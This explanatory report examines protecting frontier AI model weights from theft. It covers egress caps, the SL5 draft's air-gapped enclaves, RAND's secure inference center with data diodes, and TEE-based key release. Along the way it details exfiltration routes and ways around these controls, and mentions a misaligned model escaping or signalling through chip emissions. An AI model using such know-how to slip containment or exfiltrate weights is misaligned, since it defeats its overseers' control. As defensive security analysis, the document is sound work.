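Dedicated hardware offers the best protection if nobody can change the limit remotely. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, proposed outbound cables that can physically carry data only at a low rate. Splitters on the fiber would copy the signal to several independent meters with no internet connection, which staff would read from a display. Some meters could come from a separate manufacturer in case one supplier's hardware had a backdoor. However, someone has to replace equipment whenever the service outgrows its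 cap. An operator could combine a hardware limit set safely above peak demand with a lower, adjustable limit in the switch.

Whatever equipment is used, it has to cover every outbound connection. If a forgotten backup link can carry 1 gigabit per second, an attacker can send the 2-terabyte model over it in under five hours.

The operator also needs to move weights. Sending a finished model to an inference site at 1 megabyte per second would take the same 23 days, and training one model across several sites involves much heavier traffic. These transfers need a separate route with a fixed destination, encryption, and short-lived approval from two people. Anthropic already limits how long access to weights lasts and requires a second person to approve it. Any exemption weakens a cap, and in 2025 the company said it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses in its security controls.

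### Images, video and research

Customers who want pictures and sound need far more data than those who want text. The times in this table come from applying Brown and colleagues' formula to their own assumptions: a 3.6-terabyte model with 1.8 trillion parameters, and a thief who controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data those accounts receive. That number of accounts is at the high end of what the study considered plausible.

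| What an average user receives each day | Data per user | Time to copy the full model | Time at 1/32 of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 KB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of audio | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A cap on outbound data that is loose enough for video customers would barely delay someone stealing model weights. Brown and colleagues suggested keeping the language model on separate servers and limiting what those servers can send to the servers that produce images, audio or video. The tight cap then applies only to text. This protects the language model, but the video model's weights are still protected only by the looser cap.

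A cap also makes research less convenient. Researchers often want to download large sets of results, or the internal measurements they use to work out how a model behaves. Redwood Research proposed giving them computers in a separate area beside the data center, with one limit on data entering that area and another on data leaving it. Much of the work could then stay on site. Researchers could no longer copy whatever they like to a laptop, which is a real drawback, but the cap would not protect weights stored there.

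Customers' questions don't count toward the limit because they travel inward. If a model writes several drafts and picks the best, or reasons at length before it answers, the service needs to send out only the final text. The other drafts and the reasoning can stay inside without disadvantaging anyone.

### What a cap can't stop

An egress limit protects only large files. Many companies customize a public model by training a small add-on, which may be 10 to 200 megabytes. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that if a team's normal traffic sets the cap at 0.7 gigabytes a day, an intruder could copy out such a file in between 20 minutes and eight hours. An intruder who controls the servers may not need to take the model, because they can run it where it is.

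A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a disk. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, noted that weights have to leave a data center either over its internet connection or physically, for instance on a hard drive. A person who walks out with 2 terabytes after an hour in the building moves data at an average of 556 megabytes per second, more than 500 times the rate of the cap in the first example. Brown and colleagues excluded such thieves from their study.

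Greenblatt proposed a building with a single entrance, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves and maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. He acknowledged that a storage device without metal might still get through. His personal guess was that there is about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to defeat a data center's physical security, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense. He said he wasn't a security expert.

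A later review of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) argued that forcing a thief to come in person would still be a large security gain. A hacker can work from another continent at little personal risk, while a thief carrying a drive has to get past guards who can search and detain him.

Anthropic's prototypes of isolated networks largely left out physical security. In October 2026, as it prepared to run more of its own data centers, Anthropic (2026) added their physical protection to a list of security improvements it aims to mostly complete by July 2027.

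## The SL5 draft standard and its air-gapped network

Anthropic's limit slows a thief on a network that still connects to the internet. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that Thiergart helps lead, wants AI companies to be able to remove that connection for their most capable models. Version 0.1 of its standard came out in March 2026.

Thiergart and colleagues concentrated on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Their goal is that by 2028 or 2029, a developer could reach Security Level 5 within six months of deciding that it needs to. The standard is a voluntary overlay on NIST's main catalog of security controls, so a company that already follows the catalog can see what it would have to add. An unofficial web copy of the draft, dated June 4, is still numbered 0.1, though its text on vetting has changed.

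### An attacker with a billion dollars

The assumed attacker is a state operation comparable to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of anything public and spend years on one target, with a budget of up to $1 billion. If the operation lasts four years, that is at most $250,000 per person per year, which is not especially high. The attacker's bigger advantage is what the state already has, including infrastructure and access built up over decades.

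Thiergart and colleagues also assume that the defender is a company close to automating AI research. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The design depends on this expectation because it does not provide for serving paying customers.

The company decides for itself which models are "covered", meaning capable enough to need SL5 protection. The standard also protects research code, the data that goes into the models and the answers they produce, since an attacker could poison the data or use the answers for distillation. Version 0.1 has no measures specifically to stop a misaligned model from escaping. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that nothing could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely and that strong containment would only delay an escape.

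### One network inside another

The outer layer is the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. Researchers write code and run experiments there, and less sensitive models can run there too. The network contains the weight enclaves, which are isolated subnetworks for systems that read the weights of covered models. Any training, fine-tuning, inference or interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) that needs those weights takes place in an enclave.

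An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write or edit programs interactively inside it. Answers and results may leave, but hardware caps the amount of outbound data. Thiergart and colleagues haven't set a figure for that cap. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and no network may directly connect two of them. Anything too big for the cap, such as a finished model, travels on encrypted drives. These last rules would make it difficult, perhaps impossible, to train one model across several campuses.

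The cap does little to protect algorithmic ideas, which, as RAND pointed out, can leak if someone else can see the screen. The outer air gap and the rooms around it are meant to protect those ideas.

The outer network is air-gapped only in a loose sense. It can span several data centers and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links, so its traffic leaves the buildings on cables that a state may be able to tap. Traffic on each link has to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw or backdoor in one doesn't expose the data. This also makes the link less reliable, because traffic stops if either device fails. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether two devices are enough against a state.

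### One experiment, from code to result

Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of a covered model become active when it writes insecure code. The steps below follow the draft, but the details are illustrative.

1. She leaves her phone outside, passes through a mantrap and sits down at a wired workstation on the SL5 Network.
2. She writes a program and debugs it on a small, less sensitive model outside the enclave. The program runs in a confined environment with few privileges, so it doesn't need a full review yet.
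3. She submits the finished program. Reviewers test it, and the company signs it.
4. The program enters the enclave, where each accelerator checks the signature before running it.
5. The program gives the model 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each. If it records a million numbers per token, at two bytes each, it collects 20 terabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, sending all of that out would take 231 days.
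6. The program therefore analyzes the numbers inside the enclave and produces a 5-megabyte summary, which leaves in five seconds.
7. She reads the summary at her workstation. If she measured the wrong thing, she goes back to step 2.

Going back to step 2 causes the delay. If an experiment takes eight attempts, waiting 15 minutes for a free machine each time adds two hours, while waiting four hours for review each time adds 32 hours, or four working days. Thiergart and colleagues didn't estimate the real slowdown, which would depend mostly on how fast a company can review code carefully.

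Some experiments would be affected less. An enclave accepts requests as well as code, so a researcher who needs only the model's answers can send it prompts without getting anything signed. A company could also approve one general measuring program and let researchers change its settings.

Automated research makes the problem harder because a covered model might write thousands of experiments a day, far more than people could review. Thiergart and colleagues propose running those experiments in confined environments on the outer network. To save outbound bandwidth, the covered model might send out only a plan and have a weaker model write the code.

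### Rooms built for secrets

Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets the rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. The SL5 draft borrows some of these rules. A company worried only about the theft of weights and keys may need fewer of them than one also worried about sabotage, escaping models or stolen ideas.

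Every machine on the SL5 Network, including the workstations in the San Francisco office, has to be in a red zone. A black zone has no network path to protected information, though it may be in the same building.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a red zone form an unbroken, soundproofed enclosure. It has no windows unless safety codes require them, and pipes, ducts and cables must pass through the walls without leaving gaps. These requirements are manageable for a meeting room but harder to meet in a data hall, which needs so much power and cooling that its walls have many more openings. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how far separate red zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression.

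TEMPEST is the US government's name for protection against side-channel attacks that read a machine's radio signals or power use. In a red zone, it means radio shielding, a dedicated power supply that smooths out the variations an attacker could read, and a ban on wireless devices.

Racks that process covered models get a second shield, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The extra shield is there partly because an advanced model might deliberately vary its chips' emissions to send messages. Thiergart and colleagues are still asking whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

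People enter and leave through mantraps, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Only staff with the highest clearance may enter without an escort. Taken literally, the escort rule is unworkable for an office, because every researcher at a workstation would need either a clearance meant for the custodians of the weights or an escort all day. The task force will probably have to relax it for rooms that contain only workstations.

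Guards have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Operators can't lock a running cluster in such a container, so the five-minute limit seems the right one for a data hall. The guards in the earlier break-in example needed six minutes, which would be too slow.

The company's own security chief or site security manager certifies that the rooms meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance this gives compared with government accreditation. A security chief whose employer has billions of dollars of chips waiting for a building is under pressure to approve it, so an outside inspector would be much more convincing.

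### What today's accelerators can't do

A server's main processor normally controls its accelerators, and an intruder who takes over the processor can exploit that control. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect themselves even then. Current products fall short in several ways:

| SL5 requirement | Current state |
|---|---|
| The accelerator itself blocks the server from reading its memory | On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, this depends on a protected area in the server's processor |
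| The accelerator itself verifies the code it runs | Blackwell depends on the same protected area |
| The chip resists physical attacks on its processing cores and memory | Commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against |
| Nobody can combine approved operations to leak data | Current products have no mechanism for this |
| Links between accelerators are encrypted | Available within a B200 server, where it slowed training by 11% to 24% in the tests described earlier |

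As an example of the problem in the fourth row, one approved operation might copy weights from one part of memory to another, and a second might prepare results to leave the enclave. Each is harmless alone, but an intruder who controls the order could use the second to send out what the first copied. Signing each operation separately doesn't prevent this.

Thiergart and colleagues described two possible solutions. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order, and the server's processor doesn't have to be trustworthy. A developer could instead combine many operations into one larger program and verify it as a whole. This doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it makes the software more complicated.

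Chip makers have to add hardware protections before they finalize a design, which happens years before the chips reach a data center. An AI company that wants these protections by 2028 or 2029 therefore has to persuade its suppliers very soon to include them.

### What still has to cross the gap

Training data has to come from outside the network, so under the draft it first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it for adversarial content, such as text written to plant a backdoor in the model, and people review what the software flags.

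A dataset of 20 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, takes up 80 terabytes and fits on five large drives, so its volume isn't a problem. But if the average document has 1,000 tokens, the dataset has 20 billion documents. If the software flagged only one in a thousand, people would have 20 million to read, which would take about 170 years of full-time work at a minute each. The draft lets them review a sample instead. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that even the best available detectors are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, so a state that can't reach the network might still be able to poison the training data.

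Software updates also have to cross the air gap. Fixes arrive later than on a connected network, and each one could bring in malware. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant with no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. One remedy is to use less software. Thiergart called for radically simpler systems because each additional component gives an attacker more to exploit. A data diode, which passes data in only one direction, could also let updates in without giving an intruder a way to send data out.

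Nothing on the SL5 Network is open to the public, so a company that wants to sell access to a covered model has to run copies of it elsewhere, under weaker protection, and a thief would target those copies instead. The design therefore suits models that the company hasn't released yet or never will. Thiergart asked in her talk whether developers could run inference at SL5 at all. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a separate kind of facility for that purpose and argues that operators could build one with proven technology.

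### Whether private vetting is enough

An attacker with the assumed $1 billion budget could offer a $10 million bribe with one percent of it, and many people with clean records might accept. Thiergart and colleagues sort employees into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. Everyone fills out a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire for US security clearances. The company screens people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees at or near the highest level also go through interviews, report foreign contacts and give notice of travel. Custodians of the weights also accept restrictions after they leave.

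But an employer can use only records that are legally open to private companies, so it can't check a candidate's name against an intelligence agency's files. Laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it can monitor staff.

The rule that two people must always be present helps because a spy then needs an accomplice, but it is weaker against a patient state than it looks. Suppose a company has 200 custodians, two of whom are spies, and pairs people at random for each shift. The two spies have about a 0.5% chance of working together on a given day, but a 72% chance of doing so at least once over 250 working days. Permanent pairs would avoid this problem, though they would give a spy years to befriend and recruit one colleague.

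Government clearances draw on better information, but Thiergart said that the process is too slow for AI companies and that many of their technical staff aren't US citizens. She also thought that dividing information into strict compartments, as intelligence agencies do, would reduce productivity too much. Under the June text of the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* control, a company can either apply the task force's five levels itself or form a partnership in which the government investigates its staff. The task force considers the partnership stronger but notes that it may require new legal authority.

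According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the US president directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies in a June 2026 memorandum that listed help with vetting as one form of support. Without that help, private vetting is unlikely to be enough against the attacker that Thiergart and colleagues assumed.

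### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Isolated AI systems already exist, but mostly for running finished models. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* set out a plan to work with Microsoft to install o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network early in 2025. Venado was running OpenAI's reasoning model o3 by August 28, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which didn't disclose how the weights had arrived.

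Venado has 2,560 chips, each combining an Nvidia GPU with a CPU. Researchers from three national laboratories share it for work that includes studying how plutonium ages. They send the model questions and read its answers on the classified network, so the system never has to serve the public.

This is much easier than training a frontier model in isolation. The weights are finished when they arrive and can stay unchanged for months, so nobody has to bring in trillions of tokens of fresh data or get new training code approved every day. The laboratory also had guards, cleared staff and a classified network before OpenAI became involved. The largest training clusters have around a hundred times as many chips.

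The purpose was also different. Putting a copy of o3's weights on a classified network kept the laboratory's research secret but did not protect the other copies. OpenAI was already selling access to o3, so those copies were running on servers that customers could reach over the internet.

Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), of the defense research center MIT Lincoln Laboratory, made the general case for this kind of isolation in *Securing Intelligence*. They were concerned about users' data, because a cloud provider can see everything its customers ask and Samsung's source code had leaked through ChatGPT. Their argument is good for a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency, but it doesn't show that an AI company could protect its weights in the same way.

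*Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product that lets US agencies customize Nvidia's open Nemotron models with their own data on isolated systems. Customizing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. Because anyone can download the original weights, the agencies have to protect only what they add.

### Could it stop a determined state?

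The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, published a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5. The proposal shares authors with RAND's 2024 report, so it isn't independent support for RAND's scale, but its economic argument doesn't depend on that scale. Like IAPS, IFP noted that an AI company bears only part of the harm from a breach. It added that a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. Companies will therefore spend too little unless the government pays for the security or requires it of all of them.

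The Institute for Progress (IFP) wanted the United States to prepare now, but not necessarily to use every measure immediately. It proposed a feasibility study, then small government pilots that would run models but not train them from scratch, and finally full-scale government-owned facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. A newer IFP report also recommends testing weight-security guidelines in a government facility. Starting with inference makes sense because Los Alamos has already shown that an isolated machine can run a frontier model, while most of the problems with isolated frontier training remain unsolved.

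Sceptics think the goal is unrealistic. Weights are harder to protect than a file in a vault because they are in use all day on thousands of machines that people have to repair, update and send work to. They think no arrangement could give even an 80% chance of keeping the weights from a state's top-priority operation for two years. They also expect companies to reject real isolation, adopt something more convenient and call it equivalent.

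The draft already shows signs of that. The air-gapped network has long-distance links, the company certifies its own rooms, and private checks replace government clearances. Thiergart and colleagues are open about all three. But a developer that followed version 0.1 to the letter today could not honestly claim to have reached SL5, because it would be unable to buy suitable accelerators and its screening software couldn't reliably stop the attacker in the threat model.

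The sceptics have a weaker case if they conclude that the effort is pointless. Thiergart argued that even if defenders can't prevent an attack, they can at least make it far more expensive. If stealing a model takes three years and most of $1 billion, a state can attempt only a few such operations, and the model may be outdated by the time it succeeds. An air gap also stops the many attackers who are good at hacking but can't recruit an employee or tamper with a shipment.

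Neither side has much evidence from working facilities. According to MATS, an AI safety research program, Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers, and Anthropic has its own prototypes of isolated networks. IFP suggested that the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' credentials. These attacks could start with the mock data centers, where design mistakes are still cheap to fix.

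## RAND's secure inference center and worldwide serving fleets

The SL5 draft does not accommodate paying customers, who expect an answer over the internet within seconds. AI companies serve these customers from worldwide fleets, where thousands of machines hold copies of the weights. In August 2026, RAND proposed the secure inference data center (SIDC) as an alternative for models that a state would badly want to steal. An SIDC is built specifically to run finished models and has few connections to anything else.

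### Thousands of identical copies

Suppose a company serves a 2-terabyte model from 4,000 servers in ten regions, and each server's eight accelerators together hold the whole model. The company then has 4,000 complete copies in working memory, plus the stored model files that servers load at startup.

A deployed model is more useful to a thief than one still in training, because it is finished and may stay in memory for weeks. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a defense for accelerator memory, notes that common serving software keeps the weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them repeatedly in a predictable order. This makes the service fast, but it also makes the model easier to reassemble for anyone who can read the memory.

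The company encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, so neither a stolen drive nor a tap on the cable between two regions yields readable data. It then has to guard a key, typically 32 bytes long, instead of terabytes of weights. This is much easier in most ways, but a key is small enough to pass under any egress limit, while a 2-terabyte file can be held up for weeks. An attacker who has already copied the encrypted file from poorly guarded storage needs only the key to read the weights.

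### How a server gets the key

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic, describes how to release the key only to machines that can prove what software they are running. The design relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), the hardware-isolated area used in confidential computing.

A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. The master key stays in a key management service, ideally inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key on request but never releases it. The module only has to process the data key, which is a few bytes long, and the company can store the wrapped key next to the weights.

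Preparing a model and loading it onto a server could go as follows:

1. When training ends, the company generates a data key and encrypts the finished weights with it. The key service wraps the data key.
2. The company copies the encrypted weights and the wrapped key to storage in each region. It destroys the unencrypted originals, which would otherwise be the easiest copies to steal.
3. A server in Frankfurt starts a TEE and loads a small program that decrypts and runs models. The program contains no secrets, so all parties can inspect it.
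4. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The server's hardware then signs an attestation document containing a fingerprint of the program and the temporary public key.
5. The TEE sends this document and the wrapped data key to the key service.
6. The key service checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on its list of approved programs. If both checks pass, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
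7. The TEE recovers the data key with its temporary private key and decrypts the weights.
8. The TEE encrypts the weights again to send them to the accelerators, which decrypt them in a protected region of their own memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes this last transfer.

The server's ordinary software relays the messages in steps 5 and 6, but it can't read the data key because it doesn't have the temporary private key. It also can't substitute its own public key, because that would invalidate the signature from step 4.

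The approved program handles unencrypted weights, so a hidden flaw in it would defeat the procedure. Auditing the source code isn't enough, because whoever compiles it into a working program could add code that wasn't audited. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which the developer and the cloud provider each compile the same source code and check that the results are identical.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compared three places for the key service:

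| Location | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Convenient, and may already support attestation | The provider, or an intruder in the developer's cloud account, could change the release rules |
| A machine the developer owns | Nobody can change the rules through the cloud account | The developer has to build the service securely, and requests may cross the internet |
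| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves protected hardware | Difficult to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

They concluded that RAND's top two security levels effectively require the third location. Most companies will find the first much easier.

The same technology can hide customers' questions from the company running the service, which gives developers a commercial reason to adopt it. *Private AI Clouds Are the Future of Inference*, a December 2025 forecast, put the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such services by mid-2027 at about 70%. In a survey reported by VentureBeat, however, 84% of respondents had difficulty validating attestations, and 75% said a shortage of skills was holding them back.

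### What encryption doesn't protect

The weights still have to be unencrypted while in use, because homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, isn't yet practical for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. A flaw in the TEE, a side-channel leak or a physical attack on the memory could therefore expose the weights.

*CloakLM* proposes splitting the weights into fragments and shuffling their positions in memory, so that a raw copy of the memory is harder to use. That would hinder someone who can read the memory but doesn't control the server. The serving program still needs the correct order to run, so an intruder who took over that program could probably recover that order.

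An attacker may find it easier to get the key service to release the key. If the service's rules mistakenly allow requests from outside the TEE, a stolen password may be enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic gave the example of an intruder who takes over an administrator's account on Amazon's cloud service. He finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the rules to give himself permission to decrypt them, and does so. A corrupt administrator could do the same from his own account. Permission to edit the rules is therefore as sensitive as the key, and no one should hold it alone.

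Logs help if someone can tell a false request from a real one. If each of the 4,000 servers restarts once a month, the key service handles about 130 legitimate requests a day, and a false one won't stand out. As with checkpoint reads, the service should check each request against the scheduler's records. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggested keeping the key service offline except when a server needs the key. That would be inconvenient at 130 requests a day but workable for a model that runs on five servers.

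Attackers can also use old software. Suppose the company finds a flaw in its decryption program and installs a new version everywhere. If the old version is still on the approved list, an attacker can run it on a server he controls, obtain the key through the normal process and then exploit the flaw. The company has to remove the old version from the list as well as from its servers.

### Changing the keys after a breach

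Replacing, or rotating, the master key is quick because the key service only has to unwrap the data key and wrap it again. This doesn't change the data key, so it doesn't stop a thief who already has that key. To replace the data key, the company has to encrypt all 2 terabytes again, send the new file to every region, and delete the old files. Sending the file takes about 27 minutes per region over a 10-gigabit connection.

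Revocation stops a server from getting the key again, but it doesn't remove the key or the weights from a server that is already running. The operator has to shut that server down too.

None of this helps once a thief has a readable copy of the model, because the developer can't make a stolen copy stop working. Even an encrypted copy is a long-term risk, since the thief can keep it until they get the key or someone breaks the encryption.

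Using a different data key in each region limits the damage if one key leaks. A thief with the Frankfurt key would also need the encrypted weights file from Frankfurt, and the company can cut off Frankfurt without interrupting service elsewhere. Separate keys protect weights less well than customer records, because each region holds the whole model but only some of the records.

### Why each added site increases the risk

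If each site has the same independent chance *p* of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* sites loses them is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 1% chance per site, the totals are:

| Sites holding the weights | Chance of a theft in one year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 20 | 18% | 45% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |

To keep the combined annual risk across 20 sites at the 1% of a single site, the company would have to make each site about 20 times safer. The 1% is hypothetical, but the factor of about 20 holds for any small risk.

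Real sites aren't independent. They often run the same software, so a single flaw could open all of them, and the number of sites would then matter less than the table suggests. Sites also differ in how secure they are, which favors an attacker who can look for the weakest one. If 20 sites each have a 1% annual risk, the total risk for one year is 18%. If one of them has a 10% risk instead, the total rises to 26%.

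Fleets are also becoming more varied. In October 2025 OpenAI announced deals with Broadcom and AMD to add other chips to its Nvidia fleet, and each type of chip has its own security design. Jang warned in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data center holding them. Nvidia has published a design in which a developer's model runs on a customer's premises while the developer keeps control of the weights. This could be safer than giving the customer a readable copy of the weights, but it puts another copy in a building the developer doesn't guard.

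Feldman (2026) pointed out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company can rent the server next door in a shared data center. Renting a server doesn't give a tenant access to its neighbor's memory, but it gives an attacker a legitimate place to start an attack.

Having few sites could also make international AI agreements easier to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that monitoring how a model is used requires monitoring every running copy, which is much more realistic if the weights never leave a handful of data centers.

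### What RAND would build

RAND's facility would hold only trained models. Its researchers designed the building from its purpose down to its circuits, including only the features that purpose requires. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young made similar choices in March, when they described the data center as a "factory". Unlike a general-purpose data center, which has to run whatever its customers bring, a factory is designed for known inputs and outputs.

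The SIDC is rigorously partitioned into systems that do separate jobs and can exchange only certain messages. For example, the machine that receives questions from outside needn't be able to read the weights, so an intruder who takes it over still has to get through another barrier to reach them.

Data diodes connect the partitions. A simple one is an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving side has no hardware to send light back, so a stolen password or software flaw can't reverse the flow the way it might on a firewall.

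A diode blocks the messages a receiving computer would normally send to confirm that data has arrived and to request anything missing. The sender therefore has to transmit everything more than once or add extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors.

An inference center also needs an outbound path for its answers. A diode on that path stops attackers from sending commands in through it, but weights could still leave that way. The system therefore has to control what goes through the diode and how fast.

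RAND calls for formally verified protocols for messages that cross between partitions. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or circuit follows its specification for every possible input. Testing can't cover every input, because even a 100-byte message has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof could establish, for example, that a checkpoint never passes a message longer than 4,000 bytes, whatever an attacker sends.

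The US military research agency DARPA has tried this approach on a small drone. According to Defense One (2025), researchers proved properties of the drone's flight software, and expert teams then failed to break into it. But a proof covers only the requirements that someone remembered to put in the specification, and it usually holds only if the hardware works correctly. This kind of proof also could not show that a language model's answers are true.

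### One question in, one answer out

Here is how a request could travel through a facility of this kind. The details are illustrative.

1. An analyst at a government agency types a question at an approved terminal. The terminal encrypts it, signs it and pads it to a fixed length, so that its size reveals nothing.
2. The intake partition checks the signature and the length. It can't read the question and has no access to the weights.
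3. An inbound diode carries the message to the inner partition.
4. A small, formally verified device decrypts the question and checks its format again, in case an intruder controls the intake machine. It accepts plain text but no files or programs.
5. The model writes an answer. It can't search the web or call outside software, so it works only from the question, its training and any documents already in the building.
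6. Another verified device checks that the answer is text of no more than 4,000 bytes, encrypts it and releases it. It lets out one answer per second at most.
7. The answer leaves through the outbound diode and returns to the analyst's terminal. If it gets lost on the way, she has to ask again.

In step 6, an intruder who controlled the model's servers could disguise pieces of the weights as text. Sending out 2 terabytes at 4,000 bytes per second would take nearly 16 years. Compressing the file to a sixteenth of its size would still leave a year of sending, during which no genuine answers would get out. But a 32-byte decryption key would fit in one answer, so the operator shouldn't leave encrypted copies of the weights in ordinary cloud storage.

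The step 6 limit allows 86,400 answers a day, enough for about 4,300 people asking 20 questions each. That would be plenty for an intelligence agency, but a popular chatbot might receive that many questions in a few seconds.

### Whether it can be built now

RAND states that operators can build these centers today with proven technologies. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most other purposes.

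Existing work on the individual parts supports the claim. Industrial and military operators already use data diodes, DARPA has tested verified software, and Los Alamos has run a frontier model on an isolated network. Like the Los Alamos system, the SIDC would run only finished models, so it would avoid the hardest problems in the SL5 draft.

It is less clear that anyone has combined the parts in a working AI data center. According to *High Voltage*, a project page from Galois, a company that specializes in verification, experts can take years to verify even a modest program. The RAND center that designed the SIDC conceived and funded the project, which is trying to use AI to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted connections. If it succeeds, verification will take far less work. The need for such a trial suggests that, for now, RAND's approach is practical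 for small checkpoints between partitions but not for all the software in the building.

RAND researchers have also been more cautious elsewhere. In July, Gekker and colleagues, several of whom work at RAND, ranked formal verification of security properties, such as a guarantee against unauthorized copying, ninth among the field's priorities. That ranking would be odd if the technology were ready to install.

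Thiergart and colleagues noted that accelerators have weak physical protection, but this is a smaller obstacle here than in the SL5 draft. In an isolated building with few staff, a thief would have trouble reaching the chips, and a chip with a hidden backdoor would still have to send its data through the outbound checkpoint. The checkpoint offers much less protection against sabotage, because a tampered chip could produce wrong answers in text that the checkpoint would allow.

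RAND's claim is therefore reasonable if it means that a government could start building a pilot now. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, which suggests the design is not finished. A pilot would qualify as Security Level 5 only after skilled attackers had tried for a long time to break in and failed.

### Which models belong there

Almost everyone who uses AI today should stay with the commercial fleet. A coding agent has to install software and read current documentation, and an SIDC would prevent both. An SIDC's fixed software would also be inconvenient for a company that improves its service every week.

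The SIDC's restrictions are justified when theft of a model would do lasting harm and few people need to use that model. A model that can find serious flaws in most of the world's software would qualify, as would one that a government has trained on classified intelligence. As with the SL5 Network, the owner would also have to keep the model out of ordinary data centers.

Emergency response is a less obvious fit. Comer and Young assumed that users would tolerate delays and intermittent service. That suits a team planning for an epidemic, but a dispatcher handling a flood needs immediate answers and a backup site, with the same protection, in case the first one fails.

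Between these extremes, a developer could keep its most capable model at three well-guarded sites and serve weaker models from everywhere else. Customers would hardly notice the delay, since light in a fiber takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway around the world and a long answer takes many seconds to generate. Finding enough power and accelerators at three sites would be harder, and some countries' laws require data to stay within their borders. But on the earlier assumptions, going from 20 sites to three would cut the annual risk of theft from 18% to 3% without any new technology.

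## Microsoft's Fairwater campuses: construction, scale and links between sites

Keeping a frontier model at only a few sites requires very large sites. Microsoft calls its largest AI data centers Fairwater. A private fiber network connects one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, to another near Atlanta, Georgia, so that they can train a single model together. At this size, thousands of outside workers help build the campuses, power and cooling equipment covers hundreds of acres, and the cables between campuses could send a copy of a whole model off site in seconds.

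### The two campuses

Microsoft announced the Wisconsin facility in May 2024 and started up its equipment in April 2026. On June 23, Microsoft (2026) declared it complete and fully operational. Nearly 10,000 people had worked on it over two years, and Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* reports a peak of more than 3,000 workers a day. Nearly 550 full-time employees now work there.

The site has three buildings on 315 acres, with 1.2 million square feet of floor space, 120 miles of underground power cable and 72.6 miles of piping, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*. Its power supply is less certain. Lockwood's *Mount Pleasant* gives a figure of 450 megawatts, which relies partly on photographs to match the site to an earlier project. Microsoft puts up to 72 GPUs in a rack that draws about 140 kilowatts, so 450 megawatts could run at most about 3,200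 racks, or 230,000 GPUs. The actual limit would be lower because cooling also uses power.

The Atlanta campus uses the same design and opened in October 2025. Microsoft didn't disclose the campus's cost or electricity use, but it expects the whole Fairwater network to use several gigawatts (SiliconANGLE, 2025). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

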